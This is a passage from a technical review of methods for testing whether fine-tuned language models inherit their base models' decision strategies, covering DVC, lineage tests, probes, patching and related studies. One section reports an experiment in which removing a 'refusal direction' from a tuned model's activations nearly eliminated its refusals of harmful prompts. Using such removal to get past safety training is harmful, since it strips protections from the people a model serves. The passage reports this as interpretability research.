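Runs repeated with different seeds put an upper limit on the other results. Suppose each training run adds its own random variation to an ordering that all the runs share, and two runs have a DVC of R. By the reasoning behind the noise correction for DVC, the average DVC between the parent and these children can't exceed √R. If R is 0.81, the limit is 0.90, so a parent–child DVC of 0.80 is 89% of the maximum.

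It can be hard to find a control model that is unrelated to the parent. Kim and colleagues found that, on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. There were some 3,100 such questions, about 22% of the test, and the models' answers differed on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. If a control is related to the parent, it will agree with the parent too often, and the test will understate inheritance.

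### Correcting for item difficulty

An unrelated model shows how much agreement shared difficulty can produce. Partial correlation goes further and removes that agreement from each pair. The researcher uses linear regression to predict each model's decision variable from the difficulty of the items, and then correlates what the predictions leave over. If r is the correlation between the two models, and a and b are their correlations with difficulty, then

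partial correlation = (r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Hard positive reviews have low decision variables and hard negative reviews have high ones, so the calculation, like DVC, has to be done within each class.

Suppose every model's decision variable has a correlation of 0.7 with difficulty, and the parent and child have a DVC of 0.80. Their partial correlation is

(0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.31 / 0.51 = 0.61

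If the parent and an unrelated model have a DVC of 0.50, theirs is

(0.50 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.01 / 0.51 = 0.02

Difficulty accounts for nearly all of the unrelated pair's agreement, but the parent and child still agree considerably without it.

Difficulty isn't directly observable, so the researcher has to estimate it, for example from the average decision variable of a panel of other models. The choice of panel can determine the result. In the table below, the DVC is 0.80 between any two members of the parent's family and 0.50 between any two unrelated models.

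| Measure of difficulty | Parent and child | Parent and unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Perfect measure, as above | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| One unrelated model | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Average of 20 unrelated models | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Average of four siblings of the child | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Average of a very large number of siblings | 0 | 0 |

One unrelated model is a noisy measure of difficulty and leaves much of the confounding in place. Twenty come close to the perfect measure. The siblings cause a worse problem because they share the family's ordering of the items as well as the items' general difficulty. A review's average difficulty across siblings partly reflects how hard this family finds it, so correcting for that average removes the inheritance the test is meant to detect. With enough siblings, a child that inherited a great deal from its parent looks no different from an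 unrelated model. Including the parent or child in the panel causes the same problem. A panel drawn from a public leaderboard can easily contain relatives if many of the leaderboard's models descend from a few popular base models.

Even with a good panel, the test is conservative. Suppose a parent orders reviews as most capable models do, and its child keeps that ordering only because it started from the parent's weights. The child inherited the ordering, but the correction removes it as shared difficulty. A partial correlation therefore measures only the part of the ordering that distinguishes the family from other models. The correction also misses any difficulty that the panel doesn't capture. If long reviews confuse the parent and child but not the panel, that confusion will remain in the result, whether the child inherited it or the two models learned it separately.

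### What lineage tests establish

Developers and lawyers sometimes ask only whether one model descends from another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer a statistical test for this in *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing*. They ask a model to choose a letter from a to z at random. They then search for a string of apparently meaningless words that, when placed before the request, makes the model choose a particular letter, such as "n". The search favours strings that work on this model but fail on an unrelated one. Finally, they give many such strings to a second model and count how often it chooses the intended letter.

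If the two models are independent, each string should succeed about once in 26 attempts. The p-value is the probability of at least as many successes by chance:

p = P(X ≥ observed successes), where X follows a binomial distribution with K strings and a success rate of 1/26

The second model can be one whose weights and activations are secret, because the test needs only its text output.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on three datasets each. The test detected every relationship between a model and its fine-tuned version, with p-values of at most 0.02. They also compared Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five models that they considered unrelated, and all p-values were above 0.05. When the search left out the unrelated model, some of the strings it found worked on language models in general, and the test wrongly linked Qwen to Mistral-7B with a p-value as low as 5 ×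 10⁻¹¹. Unrelated models can respond alike, which is a problem for lineage tests as well as for tests of inherited strategy.

A tiny p-value does not mean two models are very similar. With 200 strings, for example, about eight successes would be expected by chance, and twenty would give a p-value of about 0.0001 even though 90% failed. A small p-value also doesn't show that one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. The test linked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has fewer than half as many weights.

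Most importantly, the test uses a task with no correct answer, and its strings exploit quirks that may have no bearing on film reviews or mathematics. A child could keep these quirks but learn an entirely new way of judging reviews, or lose them and still order reviews as its parent does. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the p-value was about 10⁻²⁴⁰ after 100 training steps on school mathematics problems, and about 10⁻⁴ after four passes through a set of general instructions at 20 times the learning rate. The strings evidently transferred less well after the heavier training, but this doesn't show which child solves mathematics problems more like its parent.

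Researchers can still use lineage tests to choose comparison models for a test of inheritance. For example, they could check that a control model is unrelated, or remove related models from the panel used to measure difficulty. A low p-value is stronger evidence that two models are related than a high one is that they are unrelated, because heavy fine-tuning may have erased the quirks the test depends on.

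## Whether the fitted readout is the one the model uses

The main objection to DVC as a test of decision strategy is that its decision variables come from readouts the researcher fits, whereas a model answers through its own output layer. A parent and child can therefore have a much higher DVC than any unrelated pair and still not decide in the same way.

### The objection and the reply

The objection has three premises:

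1. The researcher supplies the class labels, and linear discriminant analysis then finds whichever axis separates the labelled items best.
2. A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its answers.
3. The best axis may therefore rely on information that the model ignores, or weight it differently from the model.

If all three hold, DVC shows whether an ideal linear decoder would order the items the same way in both models, but not how the models themselves order them.

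The first premise is true by construction. Qian and colleagues write that their inference from representations to strategies depends on "the assumption of optimal linear readouts". Their procedure produces decision variables even when no decision is being made, as it did for monkeys that only looked at the pictures and for raw pixels.

The second premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is good. *Amnesic probing*, a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues, removed information that a probe had found in a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result as showing that a probe's accuracy for a property need not correlate with the property's importance for the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise treats probe accuracy as evidence that information is present,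 not that the model depends on it.

How accurately a probe reads information from a set of activations may not match how much the model's answer depends on those activations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the network's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the same positions, but replacing those activations no longer affected the answer.

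The third premise holds better for some models than for others. An image classifier's last layer is a linear readout trained to separate the classes, so a readout that a researcher fits to the same activations and classes will probably resemble it. A pretrained language model's output layer scores tens of thousands of possible next tokens, and its training doesn't guarantee that the score for "positive" makes the best use of the activations' information about a film review.

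The reply is that DVC compares the part of two representations that matters for a task, not the models' answers. That is enough for some purposes. If a developer plans to freeze a model and train a new classifier on its activations, the fitted readout is the one that will be used. A researcher studying an animal's brain has no access to the true readout and can only assume one. But when a fine-tuned language model answers in its own words, the claim that it inherited its base model's strategy needs evidence about the readout it actually uses.

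### The model's own readout

In a language model that evidence is easy to get. The output layer holds one vector of weights, u, for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the product of its vector with the final activations h, after a normalisation step that rescales them:

score(token) = u_token · h

The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their total. The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

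log P("Yes") − log P("No") = score("Yes") − score("No") = (u_Yes − u_No) · h

The model's own decision variable is therefore a weighted sum of activations, like a probe's, but its axis is the difference between two rows of the output weights, so no fitting is needed.

If both readouts use the same activations, their agreement has a simple form. Let δ be the difference between the class averages and Σ the covariance matrix within each class. The fitted axis is w = Σ⁻¹δ, so the covariance between w · h and any other readout u · h within a class is wᵀΣu = δᵀu. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

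correlation of own and fitted decision variables = d′ of own readout / d′ of fitted readout

Suppose a probe separates positive from negative reviews with a d′ of 3 (93% accuracy), but the model's answers reach a d′ of only 1 (69% accuracy). The probe's decision variable and the model's then have a correlation of 0.33 within each class. The probe's ordering accounts for only a ninth of the variance in the model's decision variable. The rest comes from features of the reviews that move the model's answer without helping to separate the classes. The correlation can also be negative, as it would be for Laubrock's base model on negated statements.

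The same ratio limits what a DVC between fitted readouts can establish. Suppose a child has exactly the parent's representation, so the fitted DVC is 1, but fine-tuning has raised the d′ of its own answers from 1 to 2.7. The ratios are a = 0.33 for the parent and b = 0.9 for the child, and the correlation between their own decision variables can lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

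which runs from −0.11 to 0.71. The two models cannot order the reviews identically when they answer, however similar their representations are.

A researcher can avoid this problem by correlating the two models' own decision variables within each class. The calculation is the same as for DVC, without the fitting. The researcher also needs to check that the base model is answering the question, because it may continue the text in some other way and give both answer tokens tiny probabilities. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on moral choices. It gave both the same prompt without chat formatting and averaged the log-probabilities of the option letters over eight orders of the options. It treated a model as not engaging with the options if the total probability on those letters was below 0.5. Correlating the models' own decision variables works better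 for questions with short, fixed answers than for decisions that a model spreads over many tokens.

### Moral framing before and after instruction tuning

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a case in which the fitted and built-in readouts differ sharply. Their ICML 2026 workshop paper, *Decoded but Unused*, compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google. They wrote 100 moral dilemmas based on events in *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. Each had three versions, one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning and one abstract. The researchers asked the models whether the actions were justified and recorded the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No".

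They also trained probes to tell sympathetic versions from condemning ones and tested each probe on dilemmas it had not seen. Finally, they measured how well the framing lined up with the model's readout. At each layer, they subtracted the average activations for condemning versions from the average for sympathetic ones, then calculated the cosine of the angle between this direction and u_Yes − u_No. A cosine of 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way.

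| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | 92% | 97% |
| Average change in "Yes" minus "No", sympathetic against condemning | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| 95% confidence interval for this change | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Dilemmas where sympathy favoured "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between framing and readout, layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Probes could decode the framing from both models, but the framing affected only the tuned model's verdict. The alignment between framing and readout at layer 25 was 8.4 times as large after tuning. In the pretrained model, it stayed within 0.05 of zero in all 34 layers. Konrad and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning changed how the model reads out the representation of framing, not whether the representation exists.

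They then tested whether the tuned model uses this information. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one text, copies its activations at some layer into a run on another text, and measures how much of the difference between the two answers the copy reproduces:

recovery = (patched − original) / (donor − original)

Copying the last token's activations at layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one reproduced 89% of the difference. The reverse copy reproduced 52%, perhaps because the tuned model tended to condemn anyway. Konrad and colleagues also replaced the outputs of ten attention heads in layers 23 to 25 with their averages over all the texts. This cut the effect of framing by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Doing the same to ten random heads changed it very little.

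This is solid evidence that framing affects the tuned model's verdict through identifiable parts of the network. The evidence that framing has no causal effect in the pretrained model is weaker, because Konrad and colleagues report patching and ablation only for the tuned model. They did intervene on the pretrained model by changing the framing of the text, and the verdict did not move on average. But 51% of the dilemmas shifted one way and 49% did not, so effects on individual dilemmas could have cancelled out.

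The pretrained model's scores vary on a smaller scale, but that does not explain why its average shift was smaller. The confidence intervals imply that the shift's standard deviation across dilemmas was about 0.6 before tuning and about 14 after. The average shift was only 0.06 standard deviations before tuning and 0.9 after. The small variation before tuning may mean that the pretrained model was hardly treating the text as a yes-or-no question. Konrad and colleagues report no minimum-probability check like the one in *Principled Under Pressure*.

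The alignment figure is weaker evidence than the verdicts that a model ignores framing. At layer 20 of the tuned model, removing the readout direction from the activations reduced the effect of framing by only 20%, while removing four framing directions at right angles to it reduced the effect by 82%. Later layers can evidently turn information from other directions into a verdict, so a cosine near zero in a middle layer does not show that a model ignores the information. A large cosine does not guarantee a large effect either. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a cosine of 0.25, close to Gemma's, but its verdicts shifted by only 3.6.

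Framing shifted the verdicts of all ten instruction-tuned models in the study, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 2 to 32 billion parameters. The study compared only one of them with its pretrained counterpart, so the evidence from before and after tuning is limited to one pair of models tested on fictional dilemmas.

### What refitting hides

Konrad and colleagues did not calculate DVC, but their probe results suggest what it might have been. Linear discriminant analysis would find an axis that separates sympathetic from condemning texts well in each version of Gemma. If tuning left the texts in roughly the same order along that axis, DVC would be close to 1. A reader could then conclude that the tuned model had inherited its parent's way of handling framing, even though framing barely affected the parent's verdict and strongly affected the tuned model's.

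Refitting the readout hides the change because the fitted readout replaces the step from representation to answer, which is the step that fine-tuning altered. If the base model represents a distinction but doesn't use it to answer, a readout fitted to that model will still pick it up. A readout fitted to the fine-tuned model will pick up the same distinction, so comparing the two doesn't show whether either model uses it.

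The opposite mistake is also possible. Fine-tuning on reviews that end with a mark out of ten might make the mark easy to decode from the child's activations, even if the child's answers still depended on the wording alone. Linear discriminant analysis would give the mark a large weight because it separates the classes well, and DVC would fall even though both models still decided as before.

### Causal tests between parent and child

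Correlating the models' own decision variables shows whether they order items alike when they answer. To find out whether the same internal information produces both orderings, a researcher has to change the activations and observe how the answers change. Four kinds of test are useful for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

Ablation removes an axis. If ŵ is the decision axis scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation vector with

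h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

which sets every item's position on the axis to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the answers stay the same, the model did not need that axis at that layer. If they get worse, the model was using something that the ablation removed. Removing random directions of the same kind provides a baseline. For a test of inheritance, a researcher could record how much each review's own decision variable changes, and correlate those changes between parent and child. A high correlation would mean that the axis matters for the same reviews in both.

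Steering instead adds a multiple of the axis, h′ = h + λŵ, to test whether moving h along it is enough to change the answer. A large push can take a network into states that no ordinary text produces, so success at a large λ is weak evidence about normal use. Failure is also hard to interpret when information is spread over several directions. In *Shingeki no Features*, an earlier study of 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas in Gemma 3 4B, steering along the average framing direction recovered less than 5% of the gap between verdicts.

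Patching between models is possible because a child normally has as many layers and activations as its parent. The researcher runs both on the same review, copies the parent's activations at one layer into the child, and lets the child's later layers finish the calculation. Together with the reverse copy and the two unaltered models, this gives four combinations:

| Activations up to the chosen layer | Later layers | What an answer like the child's would suggest |
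|---|---|---|
| Parent | Parent | Fine-tuning did not change the answer |
| Parent | Child | The change lies mainly in the later layers |
| Child | Parent | The change lies mainly in the earlier layers |
| Child | Child | (the child itself) |

Copying the pretrained model's activations into the tuned model would be the most direct test of the conclusion in *Decoded but Unused*. If tuning changed only how the network reads framing, the tuned model's later layers should still produce its shift in verdict when they process the pretrained model's activations. The copy has to include every position in the text, or the later layers will still use the tuned model's own activations at the positions left out.

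The simplest test keeps the parent's axis and applies it to the child without refitting:

z = w_parent · h_child

If the parent's axis, applied unchanged to the child, separates the classes as well as an axis fitted to the child, the child still encodes the information along the same direction. Researchers disagree about whether such comparisons make sense. Konrad and colleagues avoid comparing directions between the two versions of Gemma because they regard each network's coordinates as arbitrarily rotated. That is true of networks trained separately, but a child starts with its parent's coordinates, and there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to rotate them. The parent's axis would do little better than chance on an arbitrarily rotated child, so its success is evidence that fine-tuning preserved the coordinates.

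The average difference between a child's activations and its parent's can also serve as a steering vector. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) measured this difference on the first five tokens of ordinary web text for 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose such as giving risky financial advice. Adding the difference to the child's activations made the child produce text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests. Removing the difference made the child worse on its fine-tuning data and better on other text.

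A difference that is the same for every item acts like a shift of the criterion, which does not affect DVC. The effect may be specific to narrow training, since it mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data.

### Which directions carry over

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) applied several of these tests to base models and their post-trained versions. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with an official instruction-tuned version and a version post-trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

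The first direction concerned truth. The models saw short statements, such as claims about which country a city is in, and had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". Du and colleagues subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. This direction was very similar in the base and post-trained models. They then fitted a probe to the base version of Llama on five sets of statements and tested it, unchanged, on the instruction-tuned version with a sixth set. Across the six choices of held-out set, its accuracy ranged from 81% to 99% and was always within four percentage points of the accuracy of a probe fitted to the tuned model itself.

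Du and colleagues also added or subtracted the base model's direction in the tuned model to flip its answers, and scored the effect as a share of the largest possible change. The base direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, within 0.04 of the tuned model's own direction on every set. This is much stronger evidence against the objection than probe accuracy is, because the intervention changed the tuned model's actual answers.

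The result was different for refusal of harmful requests. The researchers found a refusal direction by comparing activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They then removed this direction while the instruction-tuned Llama read 100 harmful prompts, and added it while the model read 100 harmless ones.

| Direction applied to the instruction-tuned model | Harmful prompts refused after removal | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
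|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| Its own | 1% | 100% |
| From the supervised fine-tuned version | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. The base model's direction clearly failed in the instruction-tuned model, but adding it to the supervised fine-tuned version made that model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. The direction was also weak in the base model itself, where removing it reduced refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%. A base model that seldom refuses may not provide a good estimate of any refusal direction. If so, the poor transfer partly reflects how little refusal behaviour there was to inherit.

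Du and colleagues also patched activations between models on the statements about facts. Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. The post-trained model seems to have kept the ability to use the base model's representations and gained new representations that the base model can't use. Fitted readouts could not reveal this difference because they would treat the two models symmetrically.

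These results are averages over sets of statements. A direction can transfer with the same accuracy and average effect even if the order of the statements along it changes, so these results don't determine the DVC between base and post-trained models. They do show that an axis can persist through post-training and still affect answers. The statements were simple and unambiguous, and the results may differ for less clear-cut judgements.

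The evidence on moral judgement, where Konrad and colleagues found such a sharp change, is mixed. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* examined 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found a small set of directions that influence their moral judgements. It also recovered these directions from base models, and found that supervised fine-tuning reshaped them more than later preference training did. This fits the idea that tuning modifies what is already in the base model, but recovering a direction from a base model does not show that the base model uses it.

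### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

A direction describes what information a model uses at one point, and a circuit describes which components pass it on. In 2024, Prakash and colleagues compared circuits for entity tracking, which means keeping track of facts such as which object is in which box. They found that fine-tuning strengthened the base Llama model's existing circuit rather than building a new one. That same year, Jain and colleagues reached a similar view from small synthetic tasks, describing fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around abilities from pretraining.

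According to a summary by Li and colleagues, a later study by Wang and colleagues (2025) followed circuits through successive stages of fine-tuning on mathematical tasks and found that the connections between components changed more than the set of components did. A parent and child could therefore share nearly all the components of a circuit but combine them differently, in which case counting shared components would overstate what the child inherited.

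Instruction tuning can also change the strength of a circuit. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured the effects of individual attention heads on pairs of texts with moral content, in base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Each head's share of the total effect changed little with tuning, but the total fell by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and by 46% in Qwen2.5-3B, and rose by 20% in Qwen2.5-14B. In these models, moral content already had measurable effects before instruction tuning. Konrad and colleagues' account of a representation that is present but unused may therefore apply only to framing, to Gemma or to their prompts.

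Li and colleagues found that the layers that change most are often not the most important ones, and they call the correlation between change and importance weak. This finding is also relevant to circuits. Attention patterns changed throughout the network, but the important connections were concentrated in a few layers.

Their measure of importance is an approximation. It multiplies the change that a corrupted input causes in a component's signal by the sensitivity of the answer to that signal, so they did not have to test every connection separately. They checked the measure by replacing the signals in the 400 highest-ranked connections, which reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Doing the same to 400 random connections reduced it by 44% to 67%. The ranking does pick out important connections, though the damage from random ones was also large.

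Li and colleagues ranked connections only in the fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether the parents relied on the same ones. Finding out would require ranking each parent's connections in the same way, on items the parent can already answer, and then testing whether the connections shared by both models affect the same items.

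## What comparisons of base and fine-tuned models have found

Very little of the evidence on inheritance is direct. No published study appears to have calculated DVC between a pretrained language model and its own fine-tuned versions. Such a study may exist but use another name for DVC, because different fields have their own terms for the same quantities. For example, a glossary by Laubrock pairs the term "response criterion" from psychology with "decision threshold" from machine learning, and the "matching index" of judgement research with the agreement of decision rules.

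Existing studies mostly compare right and wrong answers, average scores or internal components. Several compare models fine-tuned from the same base with one another, but not with the base model.

### Parents and children marked on the same questions

The closest work to a direct test comes from research on leaderboards, the public rankings of language models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined how much a company can gain by privately testing many versions of a model and submitting only the best one. The gain depends on how alike the versions are, so Yang and Chen scored each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then correlated the models' scores across items. For two equally accurate models, this correlation equals Cohen's kappa.

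One analysis of existing data with 100 prompt formats compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The correlation between the base and tuned versions was about 0.65 for Llama-3-8B, 0.53 for Mistral-7B and 0.44 for Gemma-7B. Models from different providers had correlations of 0.33 to 0.50. A shared base therefore tends to raise agreement, but the two Gemma models were no more alike than some unrelated pairs. These figures are not adjusted for differences in accuracy, which limit how high the correlation can be.

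Lighter fine-tuning preserved much more of the base model's pattern of errors. Yang and Chen trained 20 versions of Qwen2.5-7B with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen base weights to save memory. The versions differed in their training data, which was one of four separate parts of an instruction collection, and in adapter rank, number of training steps and random seed. All 20 and the base model then answered 14,042 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and 1,319 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

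Across the 190 pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base model, the correlation ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, with a median of 0.90. The correlation between the base model and its fine-tuned models was also about 0.90. If the fine-tuned models differed from the base model only by chance, their correlation with it would be √0.90, or about 0.95. The slightly lower figure suggests that the fine-tuned models share some changes from the base model, although the reported value is only approximate.

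Which part of the collection the siblings were trained on made almost no difference. The correlation between siblings was only 0.01 higher when they were trained on the same part than when they were trained on different parts, and it was 0.02 lower when their adapter ranks differed. But all four parts were random portions of one collection, so this doesn't show how much a different kind of data would have mattered.

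The pooled figure of 0.90 also hides a large difference between tasks. Yang and Chen fully fine-tuned five versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation between these siblings was 0.94 on MMLU but only 0.40 on GSM8K. On MMLU the model chooses one of four options, whereas on GSM8K it writes out a solution, where an early mistake can make the later steps wrong. Pooling hides the low GSM8K correlation because MMLU supplies more than nine tenths of the questions. It can also raise the correlation when both models do better on the same test, for the same reason that pooling two classes inflates DVC.

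Fine-tuning also made the small model worse at mathematics. The base model solved 63% of the GSM8K problems, while ten fine-tuned versions (the five above and five trained with LoRA) solved between 14% and 41%. These differences in accuracy limit how strongly the models' results can correlate. The correlation cannot exceed 0.48 between two models that score 14% and 41%, or 0.31 between a fine-tuned version at 14% and the base model at 63%. But unequal accuracy does not fully explain why the fine-tuned versions disagreed with each other, because pairs with nearly equal average scores on the two tests also agreed far less than the pooled figure suggests.

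Scoring answers as right or wrong can't show whether fine-tuning changed a model's representation or its readout. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examined both by measuring how strongly models connect a person's scores on different psychological scales, expressed as a slope. Probes recovered similar slopes from the activations of two base models and their instruction-tuned versions. In the models' own answers, the slope was higher after instruction tuning, by an average of 0.22 across seven pairs. This resembles the result on moral framing in Gemma, where tuning changed how the model used information that was already present. But a slope summarises a whole set of predictions, so it can stay the same even if the model reorders individual cases.

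### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used the design with two base models and two datasets to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. They call the method cross-tuning.

Itzhak and colleagues used two base models whose training data are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Developers had already fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak's team fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, using high-rank LoRA adapters and three random seeds, which produced 12 models. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2.

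They then tested the models for 32 biases. Thirty came from a benchmark with 200 business scenarios per bias and five variations of each scenario, or 30,000 test cases in total. Each case has a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, a quality assurance manager decides what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The biased version has an earlier question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%.

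If a₁ is the answer to the neutral version and a₂ the answer to the biased one, a simplified form of the score is

bias = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a bias in the expected direction. A model that allocates 60% without the anchor and 75% with it has an anchoring score of 0.2.

Random seeds considerably affected individual biases. The three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for in-group bias, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. Averaging over seeds gave more stable scores, which correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

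To compare the influence of base model and data, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a vector and grouped the vectors in several ways. They measured the quality of each grouping with, among other things, the silhouette score. For one model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

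The average over models is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that are no better than arbitrary.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| K-means, an algorithm that sees only the scores | 0.104 | 0.052 |

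Grouping by base model was significantly better than chance in both columns, while grouping by fine-tuning data was significantly better only for the scenario scores. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that instruction tuning makes smaller adjustments.

The ranking is clear, but all the silhouette scores are close to zero. With one score per bias, models with the same base were about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same data were about 4% closer than models with different data. The table below shows correlations between combinations across the 32 biases, using each combination's published scores averaged over its three seeds.

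| What the two models share | Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | OLMo on Tulu-2, OLMo on Flan | 0.49 |
| Base model | T5 on Flan, T5 on Tulu-2 | 0.33 |
| Fine-tuning data | OLMo on Tulu-2, T5 on Tulu-2 | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning data | OLMo on Flan, T5 on Flan | 0.21 |
| Neither | OLMo on Tulu-2, T5 on Flan | 0.28 |
| Neither | OLMo on Flan, T5 on Tulu-2 | 0.23 |

On average, sharing a base model raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.41, while sharing fine-tuning data raises it only to 0.29. Each correlation is calculated from only 32 biases and has a standard error of about 0.15, so these figures are consistent with Itzhak and colleagues' conclusion but cannot establish it on their own.

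The effect of the base model is especially clear in belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it is logically valid. The scores below are for valid arguments.

| Base model | Before fine-tuning | After Tulu-2 | After Flan |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Fine-tuning on either dataset moved OLMo's bias score in one direction and T5's in the other. Neither base model's score differed significantly from zero, so the fine-tuned models did not get this bias by copying their base model's answers, and testing the base models would not have revealed how the fine-tuned models would behave. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a "latent bias" that fine-tuning brings out. If so, a fine-tuned model can inherit a tendency to respond to training in a certain way without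 inheriting its base model's decisions.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, so any of these differences could have produced the contrast. A replication used six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned, three based on Llama2-7B and three on Mistral-7B. Grouping by base model gave a silhouette of 0.096, and grouping by fine-tuning data gave 0.014. This agrees with the main result, but there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three. Even a perfect grouping would have a 10% probability of occurring by chance, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

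### A decision task the base model had never seen

*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) examined what a fine-tuned model uses when its base model has no strategy for the task. It trained GPT-2, a small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, on a decision task from neuroscience. In the original task, an animal watches coloured moving dots and must respond to either their colour or their direction, depending on a cue.

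Lin turned each trial into text. A context word tells the model whether motion or colour matters, and four numbers give the strength of the evidence. If c is the balance of evidence for motion, then

left = (1 − c)/2 and right = (1 + c)/2

The same formulas give the numbers for green and red. The model has to answer "Choose left" or "Choose right" according to the relevant pair of numbers and ignore the other pair.

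Lin also trained a copy of GPT-2 from scratch. It needed ten times as many examples as the pretrained model to reach the same accuracy. Lin then switched off one attention head at a time in each network. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell sharply without certain heads in the middle and later layers, and the same heads were important in versions fine-tuned with different settings. In the network trained from scratch, only the loss of first-layer heads reduced accuracy this much, and those heads attended to the numbers in the prompt.

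Two networks with the same architecture and training task ended up relying on different components, so pretraining evidently affected which ones the fine-tuned model used. But the later heads showed no task-specific attention patterns, and Lin suspects that they serve language in general. Removing them could lower accuracy just by preventing the model from producing a valid answer. In that case, the fine-tuned model inherited its ability to write an answer rather than a way of weighing the evidence. Lin acknowledges that the study covers only one task and that many of its observations are qualitative.

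### Which cue a child adopts

A base model may also influence the models fine-tuned from it by making some cues easier to learn than others. Suppose a training set contains code written in Spanish and prose written in English. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by language or by the presence of code, and the training data don't favor either cue. Its outputs show which cue it uses only when it is tested on Spanish prose or English code.

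In 2026, researchers used training sets of this kind to test how well a base model's activations predict the cue that fine-tuning picks up. They defined 37 features of text, including language, emotional tone, use of numbers, lying and the presence of a random string of characters, which gave 663 usable pairs. For each pair, they generated passages with all four combinations of the two features and trained classifiers on two opposite combinations, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then did the same with the other two combinations, for a total of 1,326 experiments.

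In each contest, they fully fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B to label the passages and separately fitted a linear probe to the activations of the unchanged base model. They tested both on the two combinations left out of training, where the features point to different labels. The margin D is the average log-odds in favour of the label that feature A indicates over the one that feature B indicates. A single number per feature, its strength s, was enough to predict most results:

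D ≈ s_A − s_B

Each feature can be given a strength, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two features' strengths predicts which one wins. Strengths estimated from all the other pairs predicted the winning feature in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes.

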